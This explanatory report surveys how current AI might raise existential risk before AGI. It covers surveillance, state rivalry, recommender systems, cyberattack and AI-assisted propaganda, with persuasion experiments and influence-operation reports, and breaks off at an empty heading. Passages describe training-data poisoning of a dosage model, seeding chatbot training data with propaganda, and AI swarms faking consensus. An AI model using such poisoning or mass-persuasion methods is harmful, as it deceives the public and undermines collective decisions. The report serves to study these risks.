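# How AI could raise existential risk before artificial general intelligence, through information security and concentrated power

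## What does it mean for AI to be an existential risk factor?

An existential risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without itself being such a catastrophe. Most writing on existential risk from artificial intelligence concerns future machines that match or surpass people at thinking and escape their control. A smaller body of work concerns the systems people already use. These can help someone spread propaganda, break into a computer network or monitor a population, and they can shift the balance of power among states, companies and citizens. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesize that some of these effects can already raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, even if nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).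 Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the terms in that hypothesis are defined.

### Extinction, collapse and permanent dystopia

Researchers usually date the academic study of existential risk to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is existential, on his account, if it is both global and terminal. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Against this he sets the endurable risk, from which people can recover or with which they can learn to cope. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable in this sense, and so would a world war with conventional weapons. (Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable, or even minor.)

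Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt a shorter definition from *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020). An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord divides these catastrophes by the kind of future they leave: a world without people, a collapsed civilisation that cannot recover, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with no way out. Lock-in is the usual term for a state of affairs, such as a regime, becoming practically impossible to reverse.

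Both definitions depend on what humanity could still become. They include permanent tyranny, even though society survives it, because it closes off those possibilities about as firmly as extinction does. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the simpler definition that counts only extinction and rejects it, partly because humanity will inevitably die out some day.

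Counting permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe matters more for AI before AGI than elsewhere in the field, because roughly half of the routes that researchers have proposed end in dystopia. If it didn't count, surveillance and concentrated power would raise existential risk only where they led to war. Bostrom's paper already described two such dystopias. In one, a small group controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, and uses it to rule the world. In the other, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. Only the first requires AGI or something beyond it. Bostrom thought the second kind of outcome, in which humanity survives but never develops further, was much less probable than a sudden disaster, and advised readers to keep it in mind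 without letting it dominate their thinking.

A harm must meet a very high bar to count as existential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and reserves "existential" for cases such as a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. By that standard, a dictatorship could use AI to rule a continent for fifty years without causing an existential catastrophe. Even nuclear war may not qualify. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that he knows of no scientific pathway from all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, nor of a solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation, although he expects the arsenals to grow. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demoted historical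 violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but whether a harm threatens humanity's long-term future remains a separate question, because a harm can be enormous, and a good reason to act, without doing so.

### Risk factors

Ord's standard example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war could end as the world wars did, with tens of millions dead and humanity's prospects intact. It could also push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to pay for the development of worse ones, and it would make cooperation against every other danger harder. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explains how to think about its contribution: compare the world as it is with one in which great-power war could not happen, and ask how much less existential risk the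 second world would face. (His own guess was about a tenth less over the coming century.)

The same comparison works for AI. AI-made propaganda, for example, is a risk factor if a pandemic would be less likely to destroy civilisation in a world without such propaganda but otherwise identical to ours. In this example the pathogen is the immediate cause of the deaths, so an investigator who looked only at immediate causes would never mention AI.

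Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Someone who calls AI surveillance "an existential risk" may mean that it could itself be the catastrophe, or only that it makes one more likely. To call AI a risk factor is to make the second claim, which is easier to defend. Kasirzadeh also makes the still stronger claim that many smaller harms could gradually weaken a society until an ordinary shock makes it collapse.

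Ord himself worried that people would use the concept of a risk factor to justify working on whatever they already cared about, and that attention would drift away from specific dangers. Almost anything that matters to a society, including better schooling, has some effect on how well it would handle a catastrophe. This worry applies fairly strongly to AI, which affects nearly everything. Calling AI a risk factor tells us little unless we can name the catastrophe, describe the mechanism and estimate at least roughly how large the effect is.

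Ord calls a condition that makes existential catastrophe less likely a security factor, which EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* presents as the opposite of a risk factor. A technology can be both, as AI is when it helps attackers write malicious software and also helps defenders monitor networks and spot intruders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could greatly reduce existential risk and say they do not try to work out the net effect. AI could therefore raise risk in every way they describe and still make humanity safer on balance.

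### Misuse, accident and structure

Discussions of AI used to divide its possible harms into two kinds, misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third kind, which they call structural.

Misuse means that somebody uses AI unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious. In automated phishing, for example, a criminal uses a program to write messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended, such as when a face-recognition camera matches a passer-by to the wrong name and the police arrest her.

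Structural risk can arise without malice or malfunction, when a technology works as intended but changes people's incentives in ways that lead to harm. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is cyberattack. Suppose that AI shifts the offence–defence balance by strengthening attackers more than defenders. Each state then has more reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis begins, even if it wants only to protect itself. The rivals cannot easily tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack, so they have more reason to do the same and to escalate quickly. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Replacing one hostile general with a peaceable one would not remove it. Roughly, Zwetsloot and Dafoe count a risk as structural if the danger would stay about the same when any single person behaved better.

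Their historical parallel is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they did not malfunction. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, and anyone who tries to show a structural effect of AI will face the same difficulty. A change in governments' incentives leaves much less evidence than a phishing campaign, which has messages and victims that investigators can identify.

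In practice, the categories overlap. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would have made the death an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Grey and Segerie use newer categories: misuse, misalignment (the AI system pursues goals that its makers did not want) and systemic risk. They too concede that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one large catalogue do not fit cleanly into one category.

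### Information security and power

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen sort the effects of present AI under two broad headings, and both use familiar words in slightly unfamiliar ways.

Engineers use "information security" to mean protecting computers and data from people who should not read, alter or block them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen extend the term to what they call the information ecosystem, the search engines, social media and news from which people learn what is going on, so that it also covers the reliability of the information people act on. The two parts involve different technologies and different experts, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. They are connected because both affect decisions. A health ministry that has lost its case records to an intruder and a public that believes a false rumour about a vaccine are both badly placed to deal with an epidemic.

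Power is the ability to secure the outcomes one wants against the resistance of others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen examine it in three relationships: between states, between states and large technology companies, and between states and their own citizens. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can get their way over others' objections. Money is a poor measure of power. A very rich company that obeys every law a parliament passes has less power over that parliament than a poorer company that can make it back down. If cameras and automated searches make it more dangerous to organise a protest, a government's power over its citizens grows because they can resist less, even if its leaders gain no new ambitions or weapons.

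### What "before AGI" means

AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the period "before AGI" has no clear end.

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) is the best-known attempt to define the period. It defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are building with a clear path to deployment and no need for a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls between the two. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow these terms, and their argument concerns near-term systems and what may follow in the decade after 2022 without AGI.

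Baum acknowledged that the scheme's categories do not correspond to periods of time, because it defines the near end by feasibility and the far end by capability. Targeting software in a B-52 bomber could stay in service into the 2050s and remain "near-term" throughout, while "long-term" AI might arrive within a few years. He also defined the terms relative to the time of writing, 2019 to 2020, and expected them to shift. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object to the whole contrast because it combines four separate dimensions on which researchers differ.

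Later AI models illustrate this difficulty. By December 2026, AI models could prove major mathematical theorems and carry out network intrusions unaided. Because these systems exist, they are near-term by Baum's definition, but they also match or beat the best human experts at some tasks, which would have sounded long-term in 2020. Neither ability shows that the models are AGI, since the definition requires breadth, but it would be risky to base an argument on the claim that they are far from it.

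An argument about risk before AGI should rest on what existing systems have done, rather than on which label a model deserves. It can use anything a present system has done, however impressive, but it can't assume powers that only a future system might have. This rule excludes superhuman persuasion, for example, which would make the propaganda routes far more alarming and is easy to include by accident under the heading of "current trends".

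### Three grades of evidence

"What existing systems have done" covers evidence of very different strength. A documented effect is something AI has done in the world, outside any test. One example is the spread of surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found AI surveillance technology in use in every major region, under democracies as well as autocracies. A tested capability is something an existing system has done in an experiment or evaluation but not, so far as anyone knows, at scale in the world. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take an example from computer security, in which adding 8% of faulty data during the training of an AI system meant to recommend drug dosages could change the dose by more than 75% for half of the patients. The result shows that such tampering can work, but not how often an attacker could get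 at the training data of a real hospital's system. An unshown step is a link that neither observation nor testing has yet supported, such as the claim that AI surveillance could keep a dictatorship in place forever.

Each grade applies to a single link, not to a whole route. Strong evidence for the first link does not establish the later ones. For example, it is well documented that during its campaigns around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency exploited features of Facebook's feed algorithm to gather like-minded users into large groups and prime them for disinformation. Showing that the groups changed anyone's vote would take separate evidence, as would showing that changed votes left the country less able to handle a catastrophe.

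No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so no one has observed the last step of any route, the one that ends in the catastrophe itself. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that people cannot manage these risks by trial and error. It would be unreasonable to demand observation of every step, or to ignore the gap in the evidence. We can still ask how far along each route the evidence reaches, and whether history offers anything comparable for the rest.

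## Which causal routes have been proposed?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their hypothesis at a conference on AI and ethics in Oxford in August 2022. Their position paper contains no new data or experiments. They looked for plausible connections between harms of AI that other researchers had documented and the sources of existential risk in Ord's book. Their diagram links AI to existential risk through five effects of AI, three on power and two on information.

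### Three relationships of power

The first proposed route is rivalry between states. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security warned that America was losing its technological lead, four years after China published a plan to become a leading AI power. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen see two reasons why this shift might be dangerous. One is the view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself because China's government would use AI to build a dystopia. They note that this view is centred on Europe and the US, and their argument does not depend on it. The other reason applies whichever country deserves to lead. Governments may cooperate less, skimp on safety and invest in autonomous weapons merely because they believe they are in a race.

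Their best example of relations between states and companies is a dispute in Australia. In February 2021 the government proposed a law to make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement. They also point out that Alphabet, Google's parent, had a yearly revenue of $183 billion, which would make it the 54th richest country by GDP. This is much weaker evidence, because revenue counts everything a company sells while GDP counts only the value a country adds, and we can't tell from either figure who would win a dispute.

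Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also examine how AI affects relations between states and citizens through surveillance: automatic face and voice recognition, predictive policing, and software that tries to read emotions from faces. They worry that the law is not keeping up. Feldstein found that even democracies with strong courts often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen doubt that less democratic governments would keep to a treaty on surveillance. They conclude only that AI surveillance "almost certainly raises the possibility" of an Orwellian autocracy, whatever its actual probability, which could still be low.

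### Two effects on information

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or search results each user sees. Companies earn money from advertising, so they train these systems to keep people on the site. Angry and emotional material is good at keeping them there, so the systems show more of it. The systems also tend to show people what they already agree with, which produces what critics call filter bubbles. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a vicious cycle in which polarised users spread more misinformation and governments that run disinformation campaigns exploit the divisions.

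Synthetic media, such as faked video, can make a false story convincing. They also help liars dismiss real evidence, which researchers call the liar's dividend. For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. Some scholars argue that a world in which truth had lost its meaning would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention this view but don't build on it.

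The other information effect is on cybersecurity, where AI helps both attackers and defenders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find the arguments that attackers have the advantage persuasive, but they call the matter disputed.

### The diagram, edge by edge

The diagram shows six hazards on the right: nuclear weapons, biological threats (natural or engineered pandemics), environmental damage, natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, unaligned AGI, and a stable repressive regime. It also shows two general risk factors, diversion of resources and compromised political decision-making, which weaken the response to almost any danger. Seven colour-coded kinds of causal link connect the parts.

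| Link | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; diverted resources |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear weapons; biological threats |
| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological threats; social media |
| Training emissions | AI itself | Environmental damage |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Stable repressive regime |
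| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Compromised political decision-making |
| Changed collective behaviour | Social media and recommender systems | Biological threats; environmental damage; compromised political decision-making |

The arms race can lead to unaligned AGI because developers in a hurry may skip safety work. This link no longer applies if nobody ever builds AGI. The race's other link still does, because a government absorbed in competition with a rival has less money and attention for everything else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that an urgent problem was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

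Great-power war could lead to a nuclear first strike, and then to nuclear winter and famine. Rivalry could also tempt states to develop biological weapons, and the treaty banning them is a weak obstacle. Its yearly budget was $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant's, according to Ord. The diagram includes cybersecurity because a state that can read its adversary's secrets, or better protect its own, may be readier to strike first.

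Someone could use AI to design a pathogen, a malicious use that would bypass the five effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledged in 2022 that this was speculative, and inferred the danger largely from AI's success at predicting protein shapes. In their diagram, the other edge for malicious use runs to social media and represents targeted disinformation. A separate black edge beside it represents unintended harm, such as filter bubbles.

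The link from AI to carbon emissions is the easiest to check. According to the cited figures, training one language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The link is real, but a single training run contributes almost nothing, since the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year and 300 tonnes is about a hundred-millionth of that.

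Surveillance and lobbying have one edge each, and the one from surveillance leads to the repressive regime. Companies with more influence over legislators could block useful laws, and disputes over how to regulate those companies could distract parliaments from other dangers. Changed collective behaviour has the most edges, because both pandemics and climate change depend on what millions of people believe and do. Natural disasters have no specific edge from AI. AI cannot make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth, but it could leave people less able to prepare for one.

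### From a recommender system to a failed pandemic response

An edge in a diagram can stand for a great many events. The blue edge from social media to biological threats, for example, contains at least seven links when written out in full:

1. Recommender systems show people more misleading or divisive material than they would otherwise have seen.
2. This material changes what they believe, or how they feel about the other side.
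3. The change lowers trust in governments and health authorities.
4. In a pandemic, distrust leads many people to refuse quarantine, masks or vaccines.
5. The pathogen is dangerous enough to threaten civilisation, yet mild or slow enough for public cooperation to contain it.
6. The refusals are numerous enough to make containment fail.
7. The deaths and disorder that follow end in extinction or in a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

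Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss the first four links, pointing to the wide spread of vaccine conspiracy theories on social media during COVID-19, but say much less about the last three. The fifth link holds only for pathogens of intermediate severity, and nobody knows how common those are. Distrust makes no difference to the outcome if a pathogen kills nearly everyone whatever they do, and if the pathogen is as mild as the one behind COVID-19, distrust can cause many deaths without bringing civilisation near its end.

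If, for illustration, each of the seven links had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all seven would hold about 21% of the time. The route still deserves consideration despite its length, because somewhat lower trust can make a response somewhat worse, and other chains may lead to the same failure. Its effect should be measured against a world without recommender systems, where some people would still distrust their governments.

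Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put two separate failures between a spreading harm and an existential outcome. People first fail to stop the harm before it becomes a catastrophe, and then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need for a future. The 2022 diagram does not show these failures separately in its short step from a hazard to existential risk.

### A tentative ranking

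Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the diagram to roughly compare AI's effects. They suggest that an effect may matter more if it works through several kinds of link or reaches several hazards. They rank relations between states first because tension between states acts on five of the six hazards. AI's impact on relations between states and citizens seems less concerning to them, since surveillance affects only the risk of a stable repressive regime. They treat cybersecurity as part of relations between states and give it no separate route to any hazard.

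The gap between "five of six" hazards and "one of six" is narrower than it sounds. Of the five hazards linked to relations between states, the edges lead directly to only three: unaligned AGI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The other two are presumably included because diverting resources weakens the response to dangers in general. But social media and company power also feed a general risk factor, compromised political decision-making, so counted the same way they would reach about as many hazards. Rivalry between states still stands out for having two kinds of link, war and the arms race.

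Counting edges also ignores their strength, and one strong edge could easily outweigh five weak ones. Surveillance has only one edge, but it leads to a regime that would itself be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. This route therefore has fewer steps that could fail than the one through social media.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen assign no probabilities, call their list of routes incomplete, and describe deductions from the graph as "speculative at best". They set AI's benefits aside, so the graph has no edges for disease surveillance or better network defence. The ranking is best read as a suggestion about where to do research first.

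### Later models

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites the 2022 paper but takes a different approach. He describes six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. He classifies each along seven dimensions: intent, competency (whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing), entity (human or machine), polarity (one agent or many), linearity, reach (whether the harm spills over onto third parties) and order (whether the harm follows directly from AI or from an earlier effect of it). War caused by an AI race, for instance, is unintended, non-linear and second-order.

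Each risk has its own flowchart. In the one for cyber offence, developers deploy a capable model, an attacker uses it, and the attack damages infrastructure or supply chains. This format is easier to examine than a web of coloured edges, and it shows where someone could intervene. But the flowcharts are separate, even though Chin accepts that the risks interact. Most also end at a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, because his definition of "catastrophic" includes several million deaths, though the one for sudden loss of control ends in human extinction. Like the 2022 diagram, the flowcharts include no probabilities.

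Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do provide a way to calculate the risk. For a given kind of cyberattack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They do this first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers with it, and the difference is AI's contribution. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of modelling to ransomware and other attacks, and expresses the result as expected losses per year.

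Murray and colleagues hope to extend the method to harmful manipulation, but they do not claim that it suits diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time. The slow loss of trust in the pandemic example looks very much like such a risk. So the best numbers so far concern cyberattack, which the 2022 paper ranked only as a component of something else, and they measure money rather than the chance of an existential catastrophe. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. They add that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which modellers can rarely justify. This assumption matters for any long causal chain, because a society that already distrusts its government is more likely to fail at several links at once.

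The 2022 diagram also leaves out feedback. The paper's text describes a vicious cycle on social media, but the listed edges run in only one direction. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, treats harmful feedback loops as a separate category because he thinks they can be the main danger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe tend to include only the loops that make matters worse, when people also notice harm, organise against it and change the rules. The objection also applies to the 2022 diagram, which has no edge for the public turning against a platform or a surveillance programme.

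### What has changed since 2022

The diagram's most outdated assumption is that cybersecurity matters only through relations between states. Chin treats cyber offence as a hazard in its own right, and Jackson and colleagues report modelling in which AI lowers the technical barriers for novice attackers and widens the range of worthwhile targets. A criminal group could shut down a hospital network or a power company without a government's backing. The diagram should at least include an edge for such attacks, though whether they could grow large enough to affect existential risk is a separate question.

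The division between states and companies also looks less clear now. The 2022 diagram shows them mainly as opponents, with companies lobbying and states regulating. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen noted an exception even then, since Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had partnerships with more than 2,000 US police departments. Jedlička now describes the leading American AI companies, their investors and government agencies as a single "tech-industrial complex", which the US government regards as critical to its military dominance. If that is right, an arms race between states could strengthen the companies at home, and the diagram has no edge connecting the two.

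AI's emissions have shifted from training models to using them. Chin's environmental flowchart starts from data centres and the growing demand for them, and the harm depends on where their electricity comes from. Counting only training runs therefore understates this route, though climate change would still have to become an existential catastrophe for the route to be relevant to this report.

Other writers have since added routes that the diagram lacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI-based intelligence gathering could reveal the positions of nuclear submarines and so weaken deterrence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a ruler with an automated army and civil service would no longer need people's cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, with no single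 breakthrough in AI. The last two papers give dystopia a much larger place than the 2022 diagram, which gives it one edge, but they also rely on AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, which is close to assuming AGI.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed a link from AI to biological risk but called it speculative. They were writing before the release of ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. By 2025, researchers disagreed about the link. Chin describes one group that found the available evidence did not show that publicly available language models significantly increased biological risk, and another that concluded recent models could give a motivated person significant guidance towards a biological weapon.

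## Can AI propaganda stop a society from responding to a catastrophe?

Propaganda could contribute to an existential catastrophe by leaving people unable to act together against it. AI could cause this only if it made persuasive or false content cheaply, the content reached many people and changed what they believed or whom they trusted, and the change was large enough to cripple the response to a pandemic, climate change or a war.

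### Making propaganda cheaply

Propagandists already use AI to write articles and comments and to fake voices and faces. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites deepfakes, which are AI-made video or audio of real people, in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US.

A propagandist doesn't need the best model either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. The second model was built from OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, so the set-up didn't rely on the small model alone. This method raised the small model's effect on people's opinions from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale, which matched a version of GPT-4o.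 Safeguards on the leading companies' models therefore can't prevent this use of AI by themselves.

Making propaganda cheaper to produce matters only if cost was holding propagandists back. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that recent disinformation campaigns succeeded mainly with "cheap fakes", crude manipulations that need no AI, and take this as a sign of how much worse things could get. But if crude fakes already work, better fakes made with AI may add little.

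### Reaching an audience

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its 2016 campaigns on Twitter and Facebook. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content there, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would not capture.

Some researchers think demand explains results like this one. They think the people who read a lot of false news are a minority who seek it out, and who had more than they could read long before AI, so increasing the supply would change little. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a related point, that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how strongly it moves each of them. A message that moves its readers by ten points but reaches only 1%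 of a country moves the country's average by a tenth of a point.

OpenAI's reports on the propagandists it has banned from ChatGPT track how far their content has spread. By May 2024 the company had disrupted five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and concluded that they were still struggling to engage real audiences, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models*. By February 2025 a Chinese operator had placed AI-written articles hostile to the US in mainstream Latin American newspapers and websites. At least one ran as sponsored content, which suggests somebody paid for it, according to Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways*. A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. Most of its posts drew few views, and Council on Foreign Relations' *The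 Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that OpenAI put it at the low end of level three on a six-level scale of reach.

The operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 did better. It was the first that OpenAI had rated level five, because politicians in several countries appeared to have responded to it publicly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. By their own account, the Russian operatives posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry.

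AI played a small part in this. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its local employees, who believed they worked for a genuine institute, produced most of the original content. OpenAI compared the think tank to a Russian operation from 2020, before tools like ChatGPT were common.

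The Iranian operation in the same report relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven Western journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces in about a dozen small and medium outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also generated batches of political comments for social media, which drew little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. In both operations, the stories spread most widely when a real publication published them. AI makes it easier to write articles for such publications, but an editor still has to accept them.

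These reports are an imperfect sample. OpenAI sees only its own users, so a propagandist who runs an open model on private computers never appears in them. On the other hand, the operators exaggerate. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for in the target countries.

Evidence about elections has a similar gap. CISO2CISO reported that before Germany's 2025 election, a probably Russian operation used ChatGPT to write German posts, some supporting the far-right AfD party, and spread them on Telegram and X. Neither those posts nor a count of deepfakes in the US midterms of November 2026 can show whether anyone voted differently. To find out, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the material with otherwise similar voters who didn't.

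### Recommender systems, swarms and chatbots

Recommender systems influence how many people see a piece of content, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a path from these systems to political paralysis, in which feeds polarise the public, voters then elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and parliaments fail to pass laws against the largest dangers. They also suggest that a system trained to hold people's attention might change their preferences, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to serve.

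It is hard to tell how much the algorithm contributes to this path. Angry people choose angry material, so if someone's feed and politics are correlated, either could be causing the other. Experimenters can determine the feed's effect on individuals by changing it for some users and not others. But such an experiment would miss any effect on society as a whole, such as politicians learning to speak in whatever way spreads best. Polarisation also existed before social media feeds, and legislatures can deadlock for reasons unrelated to the internet.

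A more recent worry about reach is the AI swarm. Schroeder and colleagues define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were detectable because they posted similar things at similar times. A swarm could avoid this pattern, since each account would write in its own style and post on its own schedule.

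A swarm might be best at faking agreement. People judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, which is reasonable because twenty strangers who reach the same conclusion independently are better evidence than one. If a single operator runs all twenty accounts, readers count one source as twenty. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass journalists and scientists until some withdraw from public life. In an epidemic, this could silence the people the public most needs to hear.

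Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are conditional on how platforms rank posts and check identities. *Science* published their argument in 2026. That October, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". The Iranian comments are a discouraging precedent for anyone planning a swarm, but we should expect to hear mostly about failures, because a successful swarm would be hard to notice. Platforms also have some reason to act, because advertisers pay for human attention and people may leave a site full of machines. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that companies would then reduce the problem to a tolerable level without trying to eliminate it.

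Propaganda would have less trouble reaching people if it came from a chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that have few human readers, and Schroeder and colleagues conclude that it does so to get them into the training data of language models. The use of this tactic doesn't show that it has changed what large numbers of people believe. A chatbot's developer could shape its answers far more directly, by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

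### Changing what people believe

Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness more thoroughly than any other part of this route. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

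Much of what people feared about AI persuasion mattered less than this instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added under half a point on average, and a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for conversation. In its American experiments, neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both studies suggest that tailoring is less dangerous than many people expected.

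Views about presidential candidates are harder to shift. David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and had each of them talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one point. The Doctor Will See You Now reported shifts of about ten points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US shift was probably smaller because American voters had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

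AI is also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the experimenters made it write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', so AI seems to persuade better because it can say more in the same conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with about 12 when restricted.

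#### Does persuasion cost accuracy?

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the experimenters told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood did not cause the extra persuasion, since a model explicitly told to fabricate was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

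In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). So although lying doesn't make a propagandist more persuasive, someone who wants to turn people against a safe vaccine only needs false claims to work about as well as true ones.

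#### How long does it last?

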